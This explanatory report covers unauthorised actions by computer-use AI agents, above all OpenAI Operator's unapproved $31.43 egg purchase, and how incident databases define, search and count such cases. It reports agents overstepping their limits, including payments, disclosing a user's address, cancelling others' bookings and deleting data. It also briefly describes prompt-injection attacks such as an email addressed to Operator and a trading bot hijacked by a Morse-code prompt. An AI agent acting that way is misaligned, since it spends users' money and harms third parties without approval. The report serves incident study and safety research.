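# Unauthorised purchases and other actions by computer-use AI agents: how incidents are recorded, classified and reviewed

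## What counts as an unauthorised action, with one purchase as the example

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a browser, apps or a whole computer. It clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, and it can pay at a checkout. AI companies offer these agents for errands such as ordering groceries, booking tables and filling in forms. Some agents have placed orders or made arrangements with strangers that nobody approved. An unauthorised action is one that the user neither asked for nor approved, even if the agent had the technical access to take it.

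Operator was one of the first such agents on general sale. OpenAI released it on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for American subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* describes how it worked. The model received a screenshot of a web page, reasoned in text about the next step using the earlier screenshots and actions, and then clicked, scrolled or typed. It repeated these steps until the task appeared complete or it needed something from the user. Because such an agent uses the same buttons and menus as a human customer, a shop does not have to build anything for it, and its order can look like any other.

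An agent gets the power to pay from its user, often through access given for another purpose. When a person logs in to a shop so that the agent can look up prices, the session stays open and the agent can do anything the account holder can. If the account has a saved card, paying takes a click. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a "takeover mode" in which the user types in passwords and payment details while Operator collects nothing. This keeps the password from the agent, but the agent can still use the open session. If a card is saved, the user has no payment details to type, so the agent doesn't hand control back to the user for that step.

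Some agents work through a delegated account instead. The user approves a connection once, and the agent's provider then holds an access token, a piece of data that a website accepts as proof of permission. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that the user may have given that approval weeks earlier. The token may still permit a checkout when the user has asked the agent only to search.

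### The Operator grocery purchase

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (February 2025), technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described a week of testing Operator. He had given it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". The search required his logins for grocery delivery services, which he supplied without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

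Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, which amounts to permission to fill a basket and read the total. Operator instead switched to Instacart, which OpenAI had named as a collaborator at the launch. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart.

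The agent had bought a dozen large white eggs for $13.19, more than double the Mercato price. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator declined an Instacart membership. It reported the purchase in its own interface only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68. No combination of the charges Fowler listed adds up to that figure, so his guess that Instacart's checkout screen had obscured some of the fees can hardly be the whole explanation. The screen may have shown a provisional figure, or the model may have misread one.

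A confirmation step should have prevented the purchase. At this step, the agent must stop and get the user's approval before a consequential action such as a payment. OpenAI had announced that Operator should ask before submitting an order, and the *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the product, lists financial transactions among the actions that call for explicit confirmation. In OpenAI's own test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, reported in the same document, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92 per cent of the cases that needed it.

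When Fowler contacted OpenAI, it replied that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his case was not the only one. It also promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, and AARP reports that agent mode comes with the same promise to ask before a purchase.

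The public evidence is thin but fairly good for a case of this size. Fowler was both the customer and the reporter, and he pieced the sequence together afterwards because he was away from the screen during the purchase. OpenAI's reply supports him on the central point, the missing confirmation, but not on every detail. The NZ Herald reprinted his article, so it adds no independent evidence. A record, meaning one entry in a database, may draw on several reports of the same event, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, which covers this purchase and dates it to 7 February 2025, draws only on Fowler's article.

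### Three questions inside "authorised"

Fowler would say the egg purchase was unauthorised, while Instacart could reasonably say it was authorised, because the order came from a logged-in customer with a valid card. They would be answering different questions. Authorisation can refer to the request (whether the user asked for the action), access (whether the agent had the means to carry it out) or approval (whether the user agreed at the moment of payment, with the item and the price in view). Fowler neither requested nor approved the purchase, but the agent had the access to make it.

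An agent told to buy a train ticket for under $50 might pay for a suitable one without stopping to ask. The user requested the purchase and the agent had access, but nobody approved the payment before it was made. Although a safeguard failed, the traveller got what he asked for, and the purchase is not unauthorised in the sense defined above. Another agent, told only to find a shirt, might go on to the checkout and ask there whether to buy it. If the user agrees, that approval makes up for the missing request.

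An agent may also lack access to a shop, even when the user has asked for an order and is ready to approve it. The agent may have no login, or the shop may want to keep agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and places orders for them. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed it in August. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the appeals court found that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's servers. The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction under computer-access statutes, and even if it stands, it cannot establish whether a customer wanted a particular order.

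Access tends to draw attention away from the other two questions because it leaves the best evidence. In an example from Luitel, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

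The request is the hardest of the three to settle, since nobody spells out every click. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for single actions. An action matches the user's intent if it serves the user's instruction rather than some other directive, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. It need not be efficient or successful. Operator's move from Mercato to Instacart passes this test, however poor the result, but the order fails because of its consequences. The test helps a reviewer sort the steps of a task, but because it relies on the word "unauthorized", someone must still work out from the user's words what he had allowed.

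### Four situations that look alike on a card statement

A card statement gives a merchant, a date and an amount. At least four different histories can lie behind the same line.

The agent may exceed its task. On the public evidence, the egg purchase is an example, because the agent was told to find eggs and it bought them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes such action, which is goal-directed but departs from what the user intended, from a general mistake, in which the agent understands the intention but carries it out badly. Fowler's week with Operator also included a general mistake. While looking for a cheaper internet plan, the agent missed a minus sign and reported a plan at $13 a month, when the page offered one for $13 less than he was paying.

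An agent may misread a broad task. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* observes that a person who asks for a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice within it. The agent could accept a non-refundable fare or add travel insurance without asking again. The same difficulty arose in September 2026, when Matt Robb had Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports, from his screenshots, that Muse gave a buyer his location and arranged an evening pickup, both without his approval. The agreed price was $10, according to Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item*, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes before leaving without the keyboard.

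Meta advertises negotiation as one of Muse's uses, so haggling was probably within the task. Giving out a home address is much harder to justify as part of it. Whether Muse was authorised depends largely on what Robb told it when he handed over the listing, and neither outlet quotes his instructions. Both rely on his account, and Mint notes that establishing why Muse acted as it did would require a log or an explanation from Meta.

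Prompt injection may redirect the agent. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI's system card gives the example of an email headed "Instructions for OpenAI Operator", which directed the agent to fill in a survey. Operator stopped and asked the user first. If the email had directed it to a shop and it had complied, the charge would have looked like any other. Nothing in Fowler's account points to an injection in the egg purchase, and OpenAI called the purchase Operator's mistake.

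Finally, a person may disown a purchase that they did approve. Someone taps "yes" on a pair of concert tickets, regrets it a week later and tells the bank that the AI did it. They may believe this, because people forget what they have approved or tap without reading. The shop and the bank have much the same evidence as they would if the agent had acted alone. A stored record of the approval could settle the dispute, and a few payment systems have begun to produce one. Luitel describes one example, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the limits that a user approved.

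| Situation | Did the user ask for it? | Did the agent have access? | Did the user approve the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its task | No | Yes | No |
| Agent misreads a broad task | Only in general terms | Yes | No |
| Hostile content redirects the agent | No, someone else did | Yes | Usually not |
| Person disowns an approved purchase | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Access is the same in every row, so proof of a valid login does little to show which case occurred. The approval column identifies the disowned purchase, provided that somebody kept a record of the approval. The three questions barely distinguish an agent that exceeded its task from one that hostile content redirected. To tell those two apart, a reviewer needs to trace where the instruction to buy came from, using the activity log, which is the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs.

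### Incident, hazard and harm

People who collect such cases also have to separate incidents from hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to harm, or could yet do so, but has not. Realised harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, as opposed to a failure that someone produced in a test or demonstration. Fowler's $31.43 loss was a small realised harm. If a researcher had got Operator to place the same order in a mock shop with a dummy card, the test would have demonstrated a weakness without causing a loss.

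*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses as well as harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, also count "near harm". An order that the agent placed and a bank employee then stopped could therefore be classified as an incident in one collection and a hazard in another.

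There are four main public databases of AI incidents. Editors build the AI Incident Database (AIID) from news and submitted reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) groups and labels news articles automatically. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies a language model to the AIID's reports. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), a 2026 catalogue, covers only events involving AI agents.

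## What the public databases contain and what their counts can show

The AIID and AIM miss different things because people write the AIID's records and software writes AIM's. This matters to anyone looking for purchases like Operator's. AIR, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and AIAAIC have narrower uses. AIAAIC's editors collect incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

### How each database gathers its cases

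The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), to which anyone can submit a report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each, and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts, so the database's contents depend heavily on what some 120 people read. Editors group reports of the same event under a single incident number and try to keep out general stories about AI risk.

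The AIID has little money. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) offers sponsorship to a small group of AI safety and compliance organisations and lists "direct input into the development of the database" among the benefits. He does not say whether sponsors would have input into which cases the database includes.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) takes its articles from Event Registry, a news service. A language model classifies each group of articles as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. Tags on AIM's front page mark both the summaries and the reasons for each classification as AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to report the contents as the OECD's official view.

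AIM processes the news in a rolling four-day window, so two articles about the same event that appear a week apart can become two entries. It also includes general stories that describe no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM and the AIID for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIM returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed the duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID returned 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and six of the 12 were individual cases.

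The MIT tracker labels the AIID's cases by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, but adds no cases of its own. AIAAIC's editors choose their entries by hand, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). AIAAIC also includes "controversies", so an entry need not describe an event that hurt anyone.

Kumar and colleagues built their own catalogue, AIR, by searching 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records, each with a supporting source and a quotation from it. A record may describe a single event, a long campaign or a software weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

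| Database | What one entry is | Who labels it | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An incident with one or more reports | Editors, with machine-made MIT labels added | 1,460 in spring 2026; numbering at 1817 or higher by late 2026 |
| AIM | A group of news articles about an incident or hazard | A language model | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026; about 17,000 to 17,600 in all in September |
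| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Editors | Kumar and colleagues give no total |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with new labels | A language model | No larger than the AIID |
| AIR | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | A curator, then a second reviewer | 487 in September 2026 |

The AIID's incident numbers had reached 1470 by the end of April 2026, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents at about that time. If the gap between the highest incident number and the actual count has stayed small, the AIID now holds roughly 1,800 incidents.

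AIM's total is less certain. When the newest entries on its front page dated from 14 September 2026, the page gave a total of about 17,629. A version of the page with an entry from 16 September gave about 17,048. A running total cannot fall unless entries are merged or removed, so either AIM did this or its figures are very approximate.

Adding the five totals would count many events several times. The AIID and AIM draw on much the same news, the MIT tracker relabels the AIID's incidents, and AIR used incident databases to find leads. If the Operator purchase appeared in three of them, all three entries would still be based on a single article by Geoffrey Fowler.

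### Searching for an unauthorised transaction

A reader of the AI Incident Database can follow the name of a company, product or person to a page of linked incidents. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page also links to Discover, which searches incident text and metadata, and to a view of each incident's labels.

Searching by name works well if the reader knows the product. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page lists only Incident 1028. The incident's record also lists GPT-4 among the systems involved but omits Computer-Using Agent, OpenAI's name for the model that ran Operator, so a reader searching for that name would miss the incident.

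Broader names are less stable. The AI Incident Database now lists the purchase under "AI agent systems", but has also filed it under an older name, "Agentic AI system". Anyone who saved the older name or used it for a count may have to redo that work.

A search using a single term can miss incidents because editors describe each event in its own terms. The title of Incident 1028 refers to an unauthorised "transaction", and its description to a "purchase without user consent". Other records describe inappropriate purchases, a transfer of tokens or a cancelled place on a waiting list. A search therefore needs several verbs (bought, ordered, paid, booked, transferred) and American spelling. People ordered goods through voice assistants long before "agent" became the usual word, so a search for those older cases also needs product names such as Alexa.

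The AI Incident Database lists "similar incidents" beneath each case. For the egg purchase, these include inappropriate reply suggestions in Gmail from 2015, Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which posted racist messages in 2016, and Delphi, a research system that gave racially biased answers about ethics in 2021. None of these incidents involved a purchase. The software selects them by comparing the wording of the records, and it cannot match cases on the basis that both lacked an approval. Readers can flag unrelated suggestions on the page.

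Labels are little better for finding similar incidents. The machine-made MIT labels on the Operator record give the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness", the cause as AI, the timing as after deployment and the intent as unintentional. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, about a Claude-based agent that ran a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal, has the same labels. A search on them would find both incidents, but it would also return any other system that failed through lack of capability, because none of the labels refers to money or approval.

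AIM has more promising labels, including one for economic or property harm, one for consumers as the affected group and one for systems that pursue a goal. Two of its entries mention purchases by agents, but a search combining all three labels would return neither. One, the OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises*, describes unauthorised card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but lists business as the affected group. The other, an entry of 12 September 2026 on Meta's Muse agent, lists consumers as the affected group and mentions unauthorised purchases as a possible result in its explanation, but its harm label is "human or fundamental rights". AIM treats that entry as a hazard because no purchase had gone wrong.

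It is better to search AIM one label at a time and read the results. Mengesha and colleagues note that AIM lets users download up to 100 results but not the whole collection, so a search that returns more than 100 has to be split into time periods.

The Agent Incident Registry's records can be filtered by vendor, level of autonomy and kind of system, including computer-use agents and browser agents. The registry also separates failures without an attacker from attacks. To find cases like Operator's, a reader can select either kind of agent, then failures without an attacker, then realised harm. Filtering by the amount lost is impractical because too few sources include it.

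### The transaction cases in the databases

| Case and identifier | Date | Amount | Reports | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's groceries, AIID 1028 | 7 February 2025 | $31.43 | 1 | The customer's own account; OpenAI confirmed that its safeguard had failed |
| Claude vending machine, AIID 1313 | 18 December 2025, the date of publication | Hundreds of dollars in total | 1 | The newspaper's account of a machine it ran itself |
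| Cryptocurrency transfer by an OpenClaw agent, AgentRisk AR-001 | 14 February 2026 | $250,000 sent instead of $4 | None listed | Weak; no reference documents the transfer |
| Place on a gym waiting list, AIID 1642 | 30 April 2026 | No payment | 2 | AIID summary; the agent's user is named |
| Grok-linked trading bot, AIID 1556 | 4 May 2026 | $200,000 in tokens | Not given in the AIID roundup | Title and date only in the roundup |
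| Card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw, AIM | None given | None given | At least 1 | General story with no identifiable buyer or purchase |

Only the first row clearly fits the subject, because a computer-use agent completed a purchase without the user's approval. The vending-machine agent's job was to buy stock and set prices. The newspaper had authorised it to approve purchases, although some of what it approved was inappropriate, and part of its loss came from setting prices to zero. The AIID uses the article's date for the case, although the machine had been in place since mid-November.

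In the gym case, the user had asked for help booking classes. The AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page describes how the agent found it could cancel other members' reservations and removed one member from a waiting list while testing this. The incident involved no payment, but the person who lost the place had no part in the task. The trading bot moved far more money than Operator did, after a stranger reached it with a prompt in Morse code. That incident belongs with cases of hostile instructions, and its title doesn't suggest that the bot operated a shop's website as a customer would.

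AgentRisk, the source of the $250,000 case, is a small website that describes its entries as "submitted by agents, reviewed by agents". The references under AR-001 link to the AIID's front page and a general list of security risks, neither of which documents the transfer. Someone handling a similar case could use the entry as a lead, but would need another source before relying on it.

AIM's OpenClaw entry has the opposite weakness. AIM's language model classed it as an incident with realised harm because its explanation includes the claim that unauthorised purchases "have already occurred". But the entry includes no details of the buyer, shop or sum, and none of the five incidents on the AIID's OpenClaw page is a purchase. The entry alone is not enough to tell whether the purchases happened and nobody submitted a report that the AIID could use, or whether AIM's model misclassified a general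 warning as a description of events.

The Muse keyboard sale also belongs with these cases. Including it would raise the number of cases but add little evidence, because the seller's account is the only source for it.

Unauthorised actions other than purchases are easier to find. At least six of the incidents under the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page concern deleted files or databases, including a company's production data and 15 years of family photographs. The difference may reflect what people report more than what agents do. People who lose family photographs have a stronger reason to report it than people who can get a refund for an unwanted order.

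### Why most purchases would never become records

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm and recognise AI as its cause. A record of the harm has to survive and reach a person who will report it. The report must then be picked up for the database and judged to be within scope. A case that fails at any of these points is not counted.

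Fowler's egg purchase reached the public record unusually easily because his card app alerted him, he knew which program he had left running, and he wrote for a national newspaper. Another customer with the same charge would probably have complained to the shop or the card company, and the matter would have ended as an ordinary refund. Someone who checks statements once a month might not have connected the charge with the agent.

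Businesses are not well placed to fill the gap. Luitel (Fortune, 2026) points out that a retailer may recognise an agent's provider without being able to identify the particular agent. A shop with fifty disputed orders from one provider's agents would have trouble telling whether a single faulty agent had placed them all. Luitel met a similar problem in his doctoral research on data breaches, where one organisation's records were split into several incomplete histories whenever its identifiers changed or failed to match.

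Some companies want incidents recorded more systematically. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, are drawing up a framework, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participating companies would have to disclose certain failures by agents and keep detailed records of them. However, the proposal centres on cyber incidents. It might not cover cases like Operator's, because an agent that buys groceries with its user's own login has not broken into a system.

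Editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October of that year, and his February 2026 roundup adds 108 for the next three months. The numbering implies another 109 from February to April. Another 148 followed from May to July, and at least 199 have followed since.

The roundup for May to July gives a good reason not to read these figures as a steep rise in harm. Atherton (2026) explains there that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to look at the local press and then work backwards through older stories. Fifteen of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he researched in those months, and that an incident may get its database number long after it happened. Eleven of the 148 fall into his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational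 misuse, and of these only the trading bot incident has a title that describes an agent moving money.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests, and the AIID gave each case its own number. In the same month, OpenAI's models compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the AIID recorded this under one number. A ranking by incident count would therefore list three for Anthropic and one for OpenAI, although the difference comes from how many organisations were involved and how the editors divided the events. The counts also depend on disclosure, so a company that disclosed nothing might not appear at all.

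### What AIR's figures measure

AIR separates realised harm from demonstrations more carefully than the other databases do, so readers can easily mistake its headline figure for a measure of danger. Of its 487 records, 336 involve a generative AI system whose agent itself acted. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 81 of these (24 per cent).

The other 255 records include weaknesses that security researchers reported before anyone was harmed, demonstrations, and failed attacks. Most are not cases of agents behaving well. Of the 336 records, 242 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only three of these involved realised harm. The other 94 are attacks seen in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 78 of these involved realised harm. The 24 per cent figure therefore depends mainly on the proportion of records that come from research rather than ordinary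 use. If security researchers published twice as many findings next year, the percentage would fall even if agents harmed the same number of people.

Kumar and colleagues tested how far the figure depends on particular sources. A standard 95 per cent interval, which treats the records as independent, runs from 20 to 29 per cent. But many records come from the same websites, so they also randomly resampled the data one whole website at a time, which widened the interval to between 15 and 38 per cent.

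Kumar and colleagues then recalculated the share of records involving realised harm with some sources removed. One security researcher's site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and removing it raises the share to 31 per cent. Removing the ten largest sources leaves 166 records, of which 67, or 40 per cent, involve realised harm. This shows how much the result depends on a few publishers, though Kumar and colleagues do not offer 40 per cent as a better estimate.

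The share of recorded cases with realised harm is 8 per cent for both assistants and systems that need approval before acting, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. These differences alone do not show that autonomy causes harm or that a confirmation step reduces the risk.

Splitting the same 336 records by how they came to light removes most of the pattern:

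| Autonomy level | Realised harm, all records | Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker | Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval before acting | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

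Events from ordinary use nearly always involve harm, whatever the level of autonomy, while researchers' findings almost never do. Researchers' findings make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants, but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. That difference alone can account for most of the rise in the share of records involving harm, from 8 per cent for assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems.

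Kumar and colleagues made a related check on the full catalogue, which also includes robots and cases where the agent did not act. They calculated what each group's share would be if every group had the same mix of disclosures, demonstrations and real events. The shares were 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent in order of autonomy, with no steady rise. They attach little weight to the exact figures because some cells hold only one or two records. Autonomy may still increase the risk, and there are plausible reasons to expect it to, but these data cannot establish that.

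The figure for approval before acting is the least informative about confirmation steps, because it rests on two events from ordinary use and people seldom report a purchase that a confirmation step prevented. AIR also classifies each event by how independently the system acted, regardless of what its maker advertised, so Operator's purchase would probably count as semi-autonomous. When a confirmation step fails in this way, the event can therefore be counted in a group other than approval before acting.

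The labels themselves also warrant caution. One curator assigned or settled them, and a second person, who could see the first set of labels, then checked all 487 records. This can catch mistakes, but it cannot show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement. They marked 113 records as debatable on who or what had acted.

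The Agent Incident Registry (2026) also declares a conflict of interest. The people who chose and labelled the records work for a company that sells security products for agents, and that company gains if agents look dangerous. The paper names their employer as Anaconda, while Enkrypt AI holds the rights to the registry. In their favour, they publish the tests that weaken their own headline figure and tell readers that the registry's counts "track who publishes". They plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data for the paper.

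### The missing denominator

Even a perfect list of unauthorised purchases would not show how often they occur. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of purchases agents made, or the number of tasks in which a purchase could have gone wrong. McGregor, who launched the AIID, draws a comparison with aviation in an email quoted in Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. McGregor says customers trust aviation more because the government collects accident reports and knows how safe flying is per mile.

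Suppose the databases listed two unauthorised purchases from one year and six from the next. If agents completed 1 million checkouts in the first year and 10 million in the second, the recorded rate fell from 2 per million to 0.6. If they completed only 2 million in the second year, the recorded rate rose to 3 per million. The counts are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from them alone whether the rate rose or fell.

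The share of unauthorised purchases that gets recorded can also change, so the number of records can rise while the number of purchases falls. Suppose a database has two records from one year and six from the next. If one purchase in 100 was recorded in the first year, there were 200 purchases. If journalists then grew more interested and one in 20 was recorded in the second year, there were 120.

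In a worked example based on their chatbot cases, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025 they estimated 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. Bad responses increased by about two-thirds, but their share of conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent. These estimates rely on figures from OpenAI and assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, with most of the rest too unclear to classify.

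The databases alone don't contain enough information to make even that rough estimate for purchases. AIM plots incidents as a share of all AI news and reports that the share has fallen, but the number of news stories is a poor substitute for the number of checkouts. OpenAI's figure of 92 per cent for Operator's confirmations had a proper denominator, because the company knew how many of its test tasks called for a confirmation. But OpenAI chose those tasks, so the figure cannot be applied to customers' actual shopping.

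The records are more reliable for questions that do not involve a rate. One well-supported case is enough to show that an agent on general sale has bought something without approval. A count that excludes duplicates and doubtful entries also gives a minimum for the true number of cases. The cases in the table put that minimum at one for unauthorised purchases by computer-use agents.

A database can also help someone with a new case find an older one to compare it with, if they search in several ways and read the source. AIR's permanent record numbers make these comparisons easier to cite.

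The range of recorded cases can also show what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared AIR with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, each of which hides an attacker's instruction in material the agent reads. AIR contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused realised harm. Operator's purchase of eggs also involved no attacker, so an agent could pass all of InjecAgent's tests and still make a similar unauthorised purchase.

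## Deciding whether an event qualifies as an incident

An unwanted purchase is added to any of these counts only after someone decides that it was an incident. The AIID's editors, the OECD and AIR's curators each use a different test. The egg purchase passes all three, but it is far too minor for AI law to require a company to report it.

### Three tests for the same purchase

Atherton and McGregor define an incident for the AIID as alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. They ask five questions about each submission. Was there a specific event? Is an AI system identifiable? Did that system help to cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Does at least one source support the essential facts? To judge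 causation, they ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system.

Four of the questions are easy to answer for the egg purchase. Fowler's article identifies the agent, the customer, the shop and the sum. The agent placed the order on its own, and OpenAI has admitted the mistake.

Whether the purchase caused harm is more open to argument, but it fits Atherton and McGregor's definition of harm better than their exclusion for "ordinary friction". They count financial loss as harm without setting a minimum, and they tell editors to look for unauthorised actions by agents. Ordinary friction includes a user's annoyance or a service outage, and someone could put a $31 grocery bill in that category. Fowler also received the eggs, so his net loss was smaller than the charge, and he does not say whether he got a refund. However, he never decided to order the eggs, which distinguishes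 his case from a customer's complaint about a high price.

The OECD's definition, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), is based on a list of harms that includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The notes place financial harm under harm to property, which covers an unwanted grocery bill. Again there is no minimum, so the purchase is an incident.

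For AIR, Kumar and colleagues require a source they could fetch and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event or weakness. The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. Fowler's statement in The Washington Post that the AI "authorized my credit card to buy a dozen eggs" would meet the quotation rule. AIR records realised harm as a label but does not require it for entry.

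Kumar and colleagues treat a proof of concept on a live product as a demonstration unless it affects a real party. Fowler was trying out Operator for a column, but his purchase would count as more than a demonstration under this rule because his card, the shop and the delivery were all real. He also had not set out to provoke a purchase. AIR has five records in which research or a responsible disclosure had real consequences. In one of them, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

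AIAAIC counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public", a condition that the other databases leave implicit. Its definition, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), also requires the event to be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Under this definition, the egg purchase was not an incident until Fowler published his article.

The tests give different answers when the details of the purchase change:

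| What happens | AIID | OECD | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the eggs without approval | Incident | Incident | Record with realised harm |
| The agent places the order and the card issuer blocks it | Incident, as near harm | Hazard, as a near miss | Record without realised harm |
| The agent asks for confirmation and the user refuses | Usually neither incident nor near harm | At most a hazard | Probably nothing to record |
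| A researcher gets the agent to buy eggs in a mock shop | Issue | Hazard | Research demonstration |
| A columnist warns that agents could buy things unasked | Issue | Hazard, if the harm is plausible | No record |

The AIID uses "issue" for a potential harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. The second and third rows differ because Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the outcome. A card issuer's fraud check is outside the agent, whereas a confirmation step is one of the agent's own safeguards. Anyone submitting a failed purchase to the AIID therefore needs to find out what stopped it.

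### Weak evidence and the $8,000 courses

Kumar and colleagues quarantined 52 leads because they could not fetch a supporting source for them. AIR's statistics exclude these leads. They also appear to be separate from the 602 candidates, since removing the 115 duplicates from that figure leaves exactly the 487 published records.

The curators marked 457 of the records they admitted as high confidence and 30 as medium confidence. A medium-confidence record relies on a secondary report because the original source was unavailable. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 22 are medium confidence, and half of those involve realised harm, compared with 22 per cent of the high-confidence records. The medium-confidence group is too small to support a firm conclusion, but second-hand sourcing seems to be more common where someone claims an actual loss, which is also where an error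 would matter most. Even a high-confidence record shows only that a credible source made the claim, because Kumar and colleagues did not try to reproduce the events.

When ranking sources for the AIID, Atherton and McGregor prefer a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or a company's disclosure, then an independent report, then a specialist or local source. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. They advise against using screenshots and reposts of untraceable origin.

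Editors express any remaining doubt with words such as "allegedly". The title of the AI Incident Database record for the egg purchase includes "reportedly", but this need not indicate unusual doubt. OpenAI has admitted the purchase, and under the current guide, editors should state an event directly once the company has admitted it.

A story about an OpenClaw agent that spent $8,000 on online courses is a harder case. *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*, a post by Sujith on a blogging site for programmers, describes a user who asked an agent to look for material on adversarial machine learning. The agent had access to a browser with a saved card. According to a quoted comment dated February 2026, the agent enrolled the user in ten courses at $600 to $1,200 each, and the user found out from the bank.

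The figures are consistent, since ten courses at those prices would cost between $6,000 and $12,000, but the sourcing is very poor. Sujith credits a "Reddit Developer Forum" without a link, thread title or username, and calls the report "confirmed" without saying who confirmed it. The post includes a table of technical causes, such as weak checks by the payment processor, but no log, receipt or card statement to support them.

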